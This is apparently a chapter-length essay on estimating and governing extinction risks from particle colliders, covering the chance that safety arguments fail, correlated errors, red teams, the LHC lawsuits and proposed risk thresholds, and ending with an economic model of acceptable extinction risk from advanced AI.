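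These are reasonable grounds for expecting mistakes in such papers, but much weaker grounds for expecting mistakes that invalidate the case for safety. The physicists corrected the errors in the RHIC reviews, and the conclusion stood.

### Two calculations about the colliders

Ord and colleagues applied their method to RHIC by examining the bound that Dar and colleagues had placed on strangelets, which comes to 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument for it takes about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance that at least one does is

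1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>30</sup> ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3 percent. This is 1.5 million times as large as the bound. Even a single step with a 1 in 10,000 chance of error would have a chance of failing 50,000 times as large.

The comparison looks worse for RHIC than it is, because 0.3 percent is the chance of a mistake and 2 in a billion is an upper limit on the chance of a disaster. Multiplying the 0.3 percent by the chance that a mistake would be followed by disaster gives a comparable figure, which would fall below the limit only if that second chance were less than about 1 in 1.5 million. The calculation also assumes that an error at any step would invalidate the whole argument, although the physicists had left wide margins at many steps.

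For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from a limit on expected deaths. They chose 1,000 purely as an illustration. With 6.5 billion people then alive, keeping expected deaths below 1,000 requires

*P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*) < 1,000 / 6.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>.

They thought it bold to put the chance that the argument fails much below 1 in 1,000, but they granted 1 in 10,000 for the sake of the calculation. The chance of disaster if the argument fails must then be below 0.15 percent, or below 0.015 percent with their preferred 1 in 1,000. Counting the loss of all future generations would make the condition stricter.

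Ord and colleagues could find no plausible combination of numbers that met such a limit without a substantial argument to support it. They concluded that the LHC safety report should not settle the question, though they did not claim that the LHC was dangerous. They wanted someone to study the chance that the safety argument fails, the chance of disaster if it does, and how many expected deaths would be acceptable.

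### The chance of disaster if the argument fails

The LHC result depends heavily on *P*(*X* | not *A*), the number with the least evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be, and they treat this as a reason not to assume that it is below 0.15 percent, or about 1 in 650. But the risk would breach the limit only if at least one in every 650 failed safety arguments concerned something that would in fact end the world, so assuming a lower number does not seem bold.

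As with the burning atmosphere, refuting a safety argument returns people to whatever they would have thought without it, but doesn't show that the disaster will happen. If they would then give the disaster a probability of *q*, and a sound argument would rule it out completely, the risk is *q* multiplied by *P*(not *A*), the probability that the argument is unsound.

This agrees with Alexander's remark that an argument with a 99 percent chance of being sound can reduce the probability of disaster by at most a factor of a hundred. The result therefore depends on the probability people start with, which cannot be derived from the formula.

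No one has a frequency for *q*, and the historical failures help less than they seem to. Ord wrote in his blog post that physicists of the 1880s would have seen no chance that an experiment could curve space and time, and would have been wrong. But none of the experiments they thought safe turned out to threaten the world, though, as with cosmic rays, nobody would be here to report it if one had destroyed it. A commenter on *When Not to Use Probabilities* similarly thinks that current theories are very likely wrong, but much less likely to be wrong in just the way that would lead us to destroy the Earth.

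Castle Bravo and the Mars orbiter are weak evidence that errors in safety arguments usually lead to harm. Harm followed soon after the error in both cases, but a hydrogen bomb is an enormous explosion even when the calculations are right, and a spacecraft arriving at a planet survives only if it keeps to a narrow path. Nobody has shown that a collider's safety depends on correct calculations. We also remember these two failures because they did harm, while an unsound argument about something that was safe all along will usually go unnoticed.

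An "unsound" safety argument can mean one with any error or only one with a fatal error, and mixing the two definitions can overstate the risk. Suppose that 1 safety argument in 100 contains an error, and that 1 such error in 100 removes the reason for thinking the experiment safe. If any error counts as argument failure, *P*(not *A*) is 1 in 100, but *P*(*X* | not *A*) must be low because most failures are harmless. If only fatal errors count, *P*(*X* | not *A*) is a hundred times higher, but *P*(not *A*) is only 1 in 10,000. Both definitions give the same risk, but taking the higher number from each gives a risk a hundred times too large. Ord and colleagues risk making this mistake, because their evidence from doses and rounding slips concerns errors of every sort, while their reluctance to go below 0.15 percent makes sense only for errors that destroy the case for safety.

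According to a correction to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord, who gave a talk on the subject in Oxford in July 2008, put the overall risk from the LHC at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. If he assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety argument was wrong, his estimate implies that the chance of disaster in that case was between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. The upper end is very hard to believe, because a dangerous black hole would still have had to meet several unlikely conditions at once.

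One can avoid choosing a value for *P*(*X* | not *A*) because it cannot exceed one. The chance that the assessment is wrong is therefore an upper bound on the risk, and *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* uses it this way. This is valid, but a perfectly safe collider would also satisfy the bound.

Still, *q* should be higher for a collider than for an activity picked at random. The physicists wrote their reports because somebody had described a specific way the machine might end the world, and other physicists took it seriously enough to do the calculations. They can also reason about *q* without measuring it, by asking which errors would matter and what else would prevent disaster if they had made one. For example, if the evidence from exploding stars had failed for RHIC, physicists would still have had reasons to think that strangelets could not form in such a hot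 collision.

### Whether the reasoning applies to everything

Mangano, who worked at CERN, was in the audience at Oxford and objected furiously. Reason quotes him as saying, "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord answered that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten humanity's existence, not to those whose results people could put right. When the magazine's reporter asked Ord whether he could name another such experiment, he looked surprised and then reluctantly said no.

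Mangano was right that any argument can fail, but a 1 in 1,000 chance that an engineer has miscalculated the strength of a shelf adds very little expected harm, so the formula gives no reason to worry about shelves. Ord's reply works less well against someone who claims that an ordinary activity threatens humanity. An experiment's safety argument addresses whether the experiment threatens humanity, so we can't use the answer to decide whether the analysis applies.

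Ord and colleagues answer this with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, or describe a plausible way in which it would. *Not* dropping it seems equally likely to lead to disaster, so the two risks cancel and people may do as they like. This is a good reply, and it clarifies that the formula should measure how much *more* probable an action makes the catastrophe, compared with not acting. That difference is zero for pencils, as far as anyone can tell, but it may not be for a collider, because someone has described a mechanism that operates only if the machine runs. However, the reply relies on setting *P*(*X* | not *A*) according to how plausible the mechanism seems, and physicists could do the same to set it very low for strangelets.

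Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, heard the proposal at the same conference and thought it amounted to banning all experiments that create new physical situations. Under such a rule, he wrote in *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008), people could weigh a rock but not purify radium, and they could expose the rock to X-rays only after showing that exactly similar X-rays hit rocks all the time. Marie Curie died of an illness caused by radiation from the substances she isolated, and as far as Yudkowsky could tell, she could have avoided it only by being too frightened to touch anything new. But radiation therapy has since saved many people.

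The proposer denied that the proposal meant a general ban, and the pencil example shows why it need not. When Curie purified radium, nobody had described how this might destroy the world, so as far as anyone could tell, the chance of disaster was no higher than for any other new activity. That reply allows most of physics to continue, but it has a weakness, which Yudkowsky's own essay illustrates. He imagines that the laws of nature had been different and that purified radium had set fire to the atmosphere. Curie would have had no warning, and a rule that applies only after someone has described a mechanism would have let her go ahead.

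Yudkowsky suggests that a supporter of the ban should therefore think about policies instead of single experiments. He imagines intelligent species in many universes with different physical laws. Some species stop all new physics experiments until they have made themselves intelligent enough to reason without error, and others continue. He doesn't think it's obvious which group would survive more often. Nobody can observe those universes, so nobody can measure the survival rates, but the comparison shows that a good safety record under our own physical laws might be partly luck.

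### Whether invented probabilities can guide a decision

Yudkowsky (2008), in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, says he would not have objected if the speaker had said, without numbers, that the papers might contain an error or the theory might be wrong, and that in either case the LHC might conceivably destroy the world. He objected to the two figures of 1 in 1,000 because "Numbers should come from numbers" and these came from a feeling. The figures made the feeling seem more authoritative than it was. They also suggested that another physics paper might settle the matter, when no paper can remove the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

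Ord and colleagues can answer part of this. A further argument can't reduce the chance of failure to zero, but it can make it much smaller if it is independent of the first, and they say they would accept this as progress. Yudkowsky's complaint about where the process would stop is fair, however, because Ord and colleagues offer a limit on *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*) but no way to tell whether a new paper has brought the product below it. Sandberg had noticed the difficulty by April 2008. In *More LHC Philosophy, This Time with Demons* (2008), he agreed that estimates based on known physics were the wrong kind, but added that it was not clear what the right kind would be.

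Yudkowsky also admitted an inconsistency in his own view. A lottery with exactly a 1 in a million chance of destroying the world would have alarmed him much more than the LHC did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He preferred to leave the inconsistency unresolved until he could see which side was mistaken. Some readers thought inconsistencies like this were the best reason to use rough numbers. One recommended making up a number and being very willing to change it when it didn't fit with the others. On this view, rough numbers help people find errors in their reasoning, even if nobody believes the numbers themselves.

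The *Physics World* columnist Robert Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, goes further than Yudkowsky. He was answering a writer who wanted to stop the LHC because of dangers nobody had thought of. Crease separates *established* probabilities, such as the chance of winning a lottery, from *fictive* ones, such as the chance that a collider will make a planet-eating strangelet. Established probabilities rest on sound principles and on records of how often things happen. To get a fictive probability, someone works out what might follow from assumed principles and starting conditions, without knowing whether all the principles are sound and without data from similar experiments. Crease calls it "folly" to act on fictive probabilities. He says someone could invent a theory on which poetry has a non-zero chance of turning people into mass murderers, and that it would be unjust to ban poets because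 of it.

The example of the poets is another version of the pencil example, and the same reply applies. Ord and colleagues' two probabilities are fictive by Crease's definition, but so are many of the probabilities that physicists offered in defence of the colliders. Jaffe and colleagues, for example, had to extend a pattern far beyond the data to estimate how rarely RHIC would make a strangelet. If we may not act on fictive probabilities, we cannot take reassurance from that estimate either. Somebody still has to decide whether to switch the machine on, and without such numbers they would have to rely on a less explicit judgement. Crease's objection is stronger against the writer he was answering, who had named no mechanism and could have made the same complaint about any machine.

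Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong too. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 percent chance that it is, and that people should really take reported risks at face value. In the example of the 1 in a billion report, the risk would then be

0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>.

That is still a hundred times the reported risk. They conclude that even serious doubt about the method should change the answer by no more than a factor of ten.

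This is correct, but it covers only doubt about the method. The 10<sup>−6</sup> in the calculation depends on the guess that disaster would follow 1 in 1,000 failed arguments. If the true figure is 1 in a million, the method gives a risk of about 2 in a billion, only twice what the report claimed.

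## Reducing the remaining doubt, and who should judge it

If physicists can't be certain that their safety argument is sound, they can support it with a second one. If each argument has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But physicists who learned the same theory, trust the same measurements and read each other's papers may well make the same mistake.

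### How shared mistakes spoil the gain

Suppose that each argument fails 1 time in 100, and that a tenth of these failures have a shared cause, such as a wrong measurement that both arguments use. The shared cause makes both arguments fail 1 time in 1,000. Each argument also fails for reasons of its own about 9 times in 1,000, and both fail this way at once about 8 times in 100,000. In total, both arguments fail slightly more than 1 time in 1,000, which is over ten times as often as if their failures were independent.

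More generally, let *p* be the chance that one argument fails and *s* the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. The chance that *n* arguments all fail is then roughly

*sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Adding arguments shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With *p* at 1 in 100, the results are:

| Failures with a shared cause | Two arguments all fail | Three arguments all fail |
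|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 percent | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | about 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, a third argument barely reduces the remaining doubt. The physicists would do better to look for what the first two have in common.

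Safety engineers call a case built from several arguments *multi-legged*. They used two legs to support a claim about the software that protects the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Littlewood, who had earlier shown how little tests can prove about such software, later studied what a second leg adds. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) separate the evidence for a safety claim from the assumptions that make the evidence relevant. In one of their examples, there is a 10 percent chance that the assumptions are wrong and, if they are right, a 10 percent chance that the claim is false. They cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumptions are wrong, so a single argument justifies only 81 percent confidence.

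A second argument of the same quality raises confidence from 81 percent to 89.1 percent if both sets of assumptions are wrong together 1 time in 100. If they are wrong together 5 times in 100, confidence rises only to 85.5 percent, and if each set is wrong whenever the other is, it stays at 81 percent.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think engineers can rarely claim that their arguments are independent, even when the arguments look very different. Engineers who discover that their tests did not resemble real use should also begin to doubt that they wrote the specification correctly, because they evidently understood the system less well than they thought. Bloomfield and Littlewood also note that physicists were overconfident about the constants of nature even though colleagues worldwide checked their results.

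Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show how much the combined confidence from two arguments can depend on their overlap. If each argument alone justifies 49 percent confidence in a claim, together they might justify anything from 49 percent, if they remove exactly the same doubts, to 98 percent, if they remove entirely different ones. If the arguments are independent, the figure is 74 percent. When assessors don't know how much two arguments overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating the combined confidence under each possibility.

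Bloomfield and Rushby also consider a program that engineers have both tested and analysed. Testing alone justifies 95 percent confidence and analysis alone 90 percent, which gives 99.5 percent if the two are independent. If the engineers are only 90 percent sure of that independence, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5 percent by 90 percent and get 89.5 percent. This seems too harsh, because it is less than the 95 percent that testing justifies by itself. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, the engineers could still rely on the tests.

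The safety case for RHIC shows how hard it is to find independent arguments. Kent had heard people suggest that the theory of strangelets and the evidence from the Moon and stars might be reassuring together, even if neither was enough alone. He had not seen this argument in print, and he warned that the two are not independent, because the bounds from the Moon and stars depend on assumptions about how strangelets behave. If the theory is wrong, these assumptions may be wrong too.

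Physicists can reduce the overlap by designing a second argument to be strong where the first is weak. Giddings and Mangano did this by using dense stars to address black holes that move too fast for the Earth to stop. Bloomfield and Littlewood expect such arguments to need more evidence because they must rely on weaker assumptions.

### Ways to catch a mistake

Other people can replicate the calculations, which Ord and colleagues consider the most effective way to remove many errors. This catches arithmetic slips, confused units and faulty code, but not mistakes that the people repeating the work have inherited. Ord and colleagues describe a data-processing error that turned protein molecules into their mirror images and led to the retraction of five papers. Anyone reanalysing the data with the same program would have got the same wrong structures. Biologists also thought for more than 30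 years that humans have 48 chromosomes instead of 46, though they could have recounted at any time. A second group should therefore build its own model and write its own code, ideally without knowing the first group's answer.

Ord and colleagues also recommend a *red team*, an idea they take from the physicist Francesco Calogero. A blue team tries to assess the risk objectively, while the red team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. The teams then repeatedly criticise each other's work and revise their estimates. This can catch dangers that nobody had considered, as well as models that people accepted because they liked the answer. It is less useful if both teams overlook the same thing. Before Castle Bravo, for example, a red team of bomb designers might also have overlooked the lithium-7.

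Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom acted as an unofficial red team for the colliders, and all found mistakes that the official reviewers had missed. A red team can do more good if it starts work before the experiment begins. Someone also needs to tell it when to stop, because its members can always think of another way the experiment could destroy the world.

Ord and colleagues think replication, independent models and red teams could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They offer no data for this, and the calculation about shared causes suggests it is optimistic. To reduce a 1 in 100 chance of failure by a factor of 1,000, the checkers would have to share fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the original team's mistakes.

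*Smaller experiments* can catch errors in the theory or the model, which replication usually can't. Kent thought that further theoretical research, perhaps combined with a cautious programme of early experiments, could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk from RHIC very significantly. Before Castle Bravo, physicists could have bombarded a little lithium-7 with fast neutrons and seen that it produced tritium, but they would have needed a reason to try it. Such an experiment tests a particular assumption, so it helps little if nobody has noticed the assumption.

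Small experiments can also miss dangers that appear only at full scale. Ord and colleagues mention a widely used program for searching lists, which contained an error that nobody found for nine years. The program failed only on very large lists, so any number of tests on short ones would have suggested it was sound.

People can also run the experiment in steps, increasing the energy or scale a little at a time and agreeing beforehand what would make them stop. This can catch problems such as the one at the LHC in September 2008. Before any particles had collided, a faulty electrical connection caused an arc that punctured the cooling system and tore part of the machine from the concrete floor. Repairs took more than a year, and CERN then restarted the collider at half its intended energy. Engineers could fix the fault and continue because the accident had damaged only the machine.

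Stepwise increases protect people from a catastrophe only if a warning comes early enough to act on. A month before the accident, the CERN physicist John Ellis told colleagues that the best way to end the argument about safety was to get the LHC working. "Within a few weeks time," he said, "we will know that LSAG was right." (LSAG was the group that wrote CERN's safety report.) The legal scholar Eric Johnson, who recounts the talk in *The Black Hole Case*, objects that a few weeks would not have shown this. In the scenarios that CERN's own physicists had analysed, a black hole might grow inside the Earth for a long time before anyone noticed.

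Vacuum decay would give no warning either. Strangelets raise a different problem, because the physicists who reviewed RHIC expected them to form more easily at lower energies. If that is right, starting at low energy might be more dangerous. Physicists therefore need a theory of how the danger changes with scale before they plan a gradual increase, and that theory may also be in doubt.

### Thresholds and people with no stake

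For both RHIC and the LHC, the laboratory that wanted to run the machine chose the physicists who reviewed its safety. Kent objects that this leaves the acceptable level of risk to the personal standards of a few scientists, whose views may differ from those of the public or of risk specialists. Álvaro de Rújula, who led CERN's panel, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound on the risk by the world's population. That calculation is routine in risk analysis, so Kent took the remark as a reason not to trust an institution's chosen physicists on questions of risk.

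He proposes that people agree in advance on how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. He also proposes that researchers find out whether an experiment meets that limit long before anyone plans to switch it on, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate.

A limit agreed in advance prevents reviewers from calculating a risk and then declaring it low enough. Without one, Kent thinks, the public may reasonably regard a safety review as public relations for a decision the laboratory has already made. He doubts that everyone will agree on a single number, but he would like to see a range of carefully argued views in print. If Pearl Buck reported Compton correctly, he chose the limit for the Trinity test himself.

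Experts with no stake are harder to find. When Johnson wrote in 2009, nearly 9,000 physicists were officially involved in CERN's experiments, and CERN claimed that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research. He notes that every expert witness in a case about the LHC would have a personal interest in the result, either in protecting a career or in not being killed by a black hole. Kent thanks CERN for financial support in the same paper that criticises its panel. His example shows that physicists can criticise a laboratory that funds them, and suggests that a rule against any connection would exclude some of the best critics.

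The American judge Richard Posner proposed a more permanent arrangement in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to the Environmental Law Institute's *The Ultimate Eco-Catastrophe* (2020), he wanted a standing body of experts to advise the public on such risks, and he thought lawyers needed to learn more science. The article adds that the meetings should be open, since physicists had discussed the dangers of colliders in private for decades. A standing body would exist before any particular experiment, so no laboratory could choose its members to suit a project. It could also apply the same standard to physics and biology. But an advisory body cannot stop anything, and its members would still depend on specialists to explain the science. (Ellis told his audience at CERN that he found Posner "really worrying".)

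### The suits against the LHC

With no such body to turn to, some opponents of the LHC went to court. In 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy in Hawaii, without a lawyer. They could not easily sue CERN in an American court, so they relied on a US law that requires the government to study the environmental effects of its major projects. They argued that the United States owed the public such a study because it had helped pay for the LHC.

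Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed *Sancho v. US Department of Energy* because the American contribution was too small a part of the project to give her court jurisdiction. She did not rule on whether the LHC was safe, but she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in the political process. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010.

European courts did not examine the physics either. A Swiss court dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity there. In Germany, a plaintiff tried unsuccessfully to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the machine from running at full power. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email that gave no reasons.

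CERN's treaties with its host countries do require it to offer some way of settling disputes, such as arbitration. As of 2009, Johnson knew of nobody who had asked for it, and he suspected that asking would be pointless because CERN would control the procedure. These cases show that a laboratory run by many governments can make a decision that affects everyone on Earth without having to defend it before an outside judge. They are not evidence of how strong or weak the safety argument was.

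### How a judge without physics could weigh the evidence

Johnson asks what a judge should do if such a case ever got past these obstacles. In American law, a judge can order someone to stop an activity until the trial is over. Under one version of the test, the plaintiffs must show that the case raises serious questions and that refusing the order would cause much more hardship than granting it. Stopping the LHC would delay important discoveries and leave thousands of people without work. But the end of the world would be far worse, so the plaintiffs easily meet the hardship requirement, and the decision depends on whether their questions are serious.

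A judge cannot settle that by checking the calculations. The hearing might be ten days after the defendant learns of the suit. Ellis also thought that even well-educated physicists from other fields might not follow the paper by Giddings and Mangano. Johnson spent far longer on the subject than a judge could, and by the end he could follow much of the argument but did not feel able to say which side was right.

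He found a precedent of sorts in a 1946 case from Kentucky, where a coal company wanted to remove the underground pillars that held up a mountain beside a railway. The trial judge refused to stop the company, partly because a landslide would kill people only if it met a train. The appeals court overruled him, saying, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds."

If judges took "at whatever odds" literally, they would be applying Manson's catastrophe principle and would have to forbid almost everything. The facts of the case support a narrower rule. Experts disagreed about how much damage the mining would do, but everyone knew that mountains can slide, and the trial judge thought some slipping was probable. In contrast, nobody knows whether a dangerous black hole can exist.

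Johnson avoids this problem by having the court judge the safety assessment and the people behind it, not the physics. The court would look for defective theory, faulty scientific work, credulity and neglect, and bias and influence. A judge can investigate much of this with ordinary legal skills. With RHIC, for example, a judge could have learned that the reviewers withdrew some of their claims after Kent criticised them, and could have asked why Brookhaven, as far as Kent knew, had not sought approval again on the basis of the revised review.

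*Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023) develops this approach into a legal rule that regulators could use as well as courts. The reviewer would decide whether the existing assessment was as reliable as it should be, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe or choosing between rival theories. If the assessment fell short, a ban would not follow automatically.

Arvidsson is right to avoid an automatic ban, because the evidence that Johnson's judge collects helps to estimate how likely the safety argument is to be wrong, but hardly helps to estimate how likely a disaster would be if it were wrong. A laboratory may write a careless report about a safe machine. The natural remedy is to order a better review from people the laboratory did not choose, and to delay the experiment until they finish.

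### Competence and capture

Physicists can fairly reply that outsiders often get the science wrong. For example, the Environmental Law Institute's article describes a bound of 1 in 50 million on the risk from RHIC as a limit on the chance of ending the universe, but Dar and colleagues calculated that figure for the risk that strangelets would destroy the Earth. A reviewer who makes this kind of mistake might stop a safe experiment or approve a dangerous one.

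The outsiders who improved the collider reviews knew enough to find the mistakes and had no part in running the machines. Kent and Tegmark are physicists, and Bostrom is a philosopher who had studied the survivorship effect. This suggests dividing the work. Specialists from neighbouring fields can check the science, experts in risk can check the conclusions drawn from it, and a body that represents the public can decide how much risk to accept.

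Opponents of an experiment might also capture the review. Physicists may need months to answer a new scenario that opponents can raise in an afternoon, and even a delay can help the opponents. Johnson points out that if Wagner and Sancho had won, the law would have required only a pause for an environmental study, but the pause might have given opponents time to turn the public against the LHC for good. In a poll that Ellis showed his colleagues, most respondents thought the LHC was not worth the risk, which suggests that this was a real possibility.

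Reviewers can guard against this by considering only scenarios with a specific mechanism, setting deadlines for objections, and refusing to reopen a question without new evidence. But these rules could exclude a real danger that somebody describes vaguely or notices late. Kent's advance limit doesn't have this drawback. It would prevent a laboratory from lowering the standard to fit its results, and its opponents from raising the standard once the laboratory had met it. But people would first have to agree on the limit.

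## How small a risk of extinction would be acceptable

Kent proposed numerical limits that he wanted people to agree on in advance. He argued that the annual chance of extinction should be far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> if only people now alive count, and far below 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> if future generations count equally. Other proposed limits are much looser, mostly because they rest on different premises.

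### From 120 deaths to 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>

Kent began with the evidence from exploding stars, which put the risk that RHIC would destroy the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million over ten years. For one person this is trivial, about the same as an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But all 6 billion people then alive would have faced it, so the expected number of deaths could be as high as 120. Under the weakest bound from the Moon, the expected number could be 60,000.

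Kent then argued that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. This follows from two standard principles of risk analysis. Rational people usually consider a gamble at least as bad as its average result, and each death is at least as bad for society in a large disaster as in a small one. Kent thought it clear that RHIC would not have obtained political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number of deaths below about ten. He would call the risk negligible only if expected deaths were well below one, which requires a chance of extinction well below 1.6 in 10 billion.

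For a yearly limit, he turned to British rules on burying nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, and it wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it fell below 1 in a million. Kent estimated that the accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. He therefore read the policy as forbidding a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five. Killing 6 billion people is 1.2 billion times as bad by this measure, so the limit becomes

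10<sup>−6</sup> × 5 / (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−15</sup> per year.

Kent calculated the stricter limit by supposing that Earth could hold 10 billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living a hundred years. That makes 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> / 10<sup>2</sup> = 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, about 10 million times the present population. Dividing the first limit by 10 million gives 10<sup>−22</sup> per year.

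The derivation depends on several premises:

- *Deaths.* The number of deaths is a fair measure of how bad a catastrophe would be.
- *Scaling.* If a disaster would kill a thousand times as many people, its probability must be at least a thousand times lower.
- *Precedent.* British policy on nuclear waste limits the chance of killing about five people, and it is a suitable standard for other activities.
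- *Worst case.* When physicists can offer only a bound, people should ask whether they would accept a risk as high as the bound.
- *Benefits.* Nothing the experiment might achieve would justify a looser limit.
- *Future lives.* For the stricter limit only, people who might live later count as much as people alive now, and there would be about 10<sup>17</sup> of them.

The premise about precedent is the weakest. The British rule limited the risk to individuals in the most exposed group, and Kent supplied the figure of five deaths himself. If the rule concerns only each person's risk, an experiment with a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone would fall exactly at its limit, because nobody would face a higher risk than that. That limit is a billion times looser than Kent's.

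His reading is closer to what people should want for extinction, since a rule that treats one death and 6 billion deaths alike is inadequate. Regulators in other industries seem to recognise this problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that they more commonly set several pairs of probability and severity than a single pair, which lets them be stricter about larger accidents. This supports the general idea that limits should tighten as the toll rises, but it does not show that a rule for nuclear waste is the right place to start.

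The nuclear waste rule is also very strict. A 1 in a million yearly chance of killing five people amounts to one expected death every 200,000 years. Kent guessed that people might tolerate nearly ten expected deaths over RHIC's ten-year run, which corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1.7 in 10 billion per year. That is about 170,000 times higher than his other standard, 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. Someone can accept everything he wrote about expected deaths and still think the lower limit is too strict.

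### Whether the multiplication is absurd

De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the upper bound on the risk by the world's population. Because the real risk may be zero, his complaint would have been fair if anyone had offered the result as a forecast, but no one had.

Kent argued that if people would refuse to run an experiment they knew had a 2 in 100 million chance of ending the world, a bound of 2 in 100 million is not enough to reassure them. They would need another reason to think the experiment safe. It was fair to test the bound on its own, because De Rújula and his co-authors had called it "safe and stringent". Kent left open whether the theoretical case against strangelets was reassuring enough without the bound.

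The same distinction makes very strict limits hard to apply. A harmless experiment may fail to meet such a limit because nobody can find strong enough evidence that it is safe. Suppose that a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. To keep the total risk below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, the chance of disaster if the argument is unsound would have to be below 1 in a trillion. Physicists may believe this about a particular experiment, but it is hard to see how they could demonstrate it.

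Kent anticipated the complaint that his limits would halt progress. He accepted that they might delay or prevent some interesting experiments, and said that people would have to reconsider any policy that proved impossible to apply consistently. But he wanted critics to identify specific activities that would cause this difficulty before anyone abandoned strict limits. That demand is reasonable for collider physics, where theorists can often improve a bound on the risk, but less reasonable for a field that has no theory for calculating one.

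### How much future people count

Kent argued that future lives should count as much as present ones. He could see no good reason to value a stranger alive today over one born in the future, and he thought our own lives have value largely because they belong to a continuing human history. He also pointed out that the British radiation guidelines protected people living at any future time at least as much as people alive now.

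The guidelines support Kent less than they appear to, because waste that leaks in a thousand years would injure people alive then, whereas extinction would prevent those people from ever existing. One can think it wrong to poison our descendants without thinking that every life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death. Kent acknowledged this difficulty by asking who would bear the loss. He thought that both the people who would never live and those of us who would have no successors would bear it, but conceded that each answer raises problems.

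Kent offered a test for readers who were unsure. Suppose a disaster kills almost everyone but leaves the planet habitable. Would it be far worse if it killed everyone? The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so anyone who answers yes must place a high value on what would have come later. Kent did not know which answer most people would give, but he thought policy should follow the majority.

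Even people who answer yes will struggle to put a number on the loss. AI Impacts cites an analysis that estimates between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>54</sup> possible future humans. With Kent's method, this range would give limits on acceptable risk from about 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> to 1 in 10<sup>59</sup> per year. No safety argument could show that a risk is below the strictest limit, because the chance of an error in the argument would always be larger than the limit.

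Future lives can also be a reason to accept a risky project. If 10<sup>17</sup> lives are at stake, a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction would lose 10 trillion lives on average. But if it also reduced some other extinction risk by 2 in 10,000, it would save twice as many. Someone who gives future people full weight should therefore care mainly about whether a project makes humanity more or less likely to survive overall. The limit of 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> then makes sense only for projects that don't reduce other extinction risks.

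### What a large enough benefit could justify

Kent thought the objection that he had ignored benefits was partly fair. His yearly limits left them out, but his judgement about 120 deaths already allowed for them, since he was asking whether RHIC would have gone ahead given what physicists might learn. An experiment might contribute to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and the chance of this could easily exceed 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. It might also contribute to a harmful discovery, but people who think that science has done more good than harm have some reason to accept a looser limit. They would then have to argue that the risk was worth taking, not that it was negligible.

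For advanced AI, the promised benefits are much larger. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for much faster economic growth. In one of their scenarios, AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once, with probability *p*, or makes people rich. If *W*<sub>0</sub> is the welfare that people can expect without such AI and *W*<sub>A</sub> is their welfare if everything goes well, the planner is indifferent when

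(1 − *p*) *W*<sub>A</sub> = *W*<sub>0</sub>, or *p* = 1 − *W*<sub>0</sub>/*W*<sub>A</sub>.

The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1 or lower, people can always become much better off by consuming more. If it is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get, so even enormous wealth adds little once people are comfortable.

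Suppose that AI raises growth from 1.75 percent to 30 percent per year and that a planner discounts future welfare by 3 percent per year. Under Growiec and Prettner's equations, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to roughly 45 percent if the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1, about 1 in 360 if it is 1.5, and about 1 in 87,000 if it is 2. Whether the planner would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 therefore depends on a coefficient that economists usually estimate from how people save, work and insure themselves.

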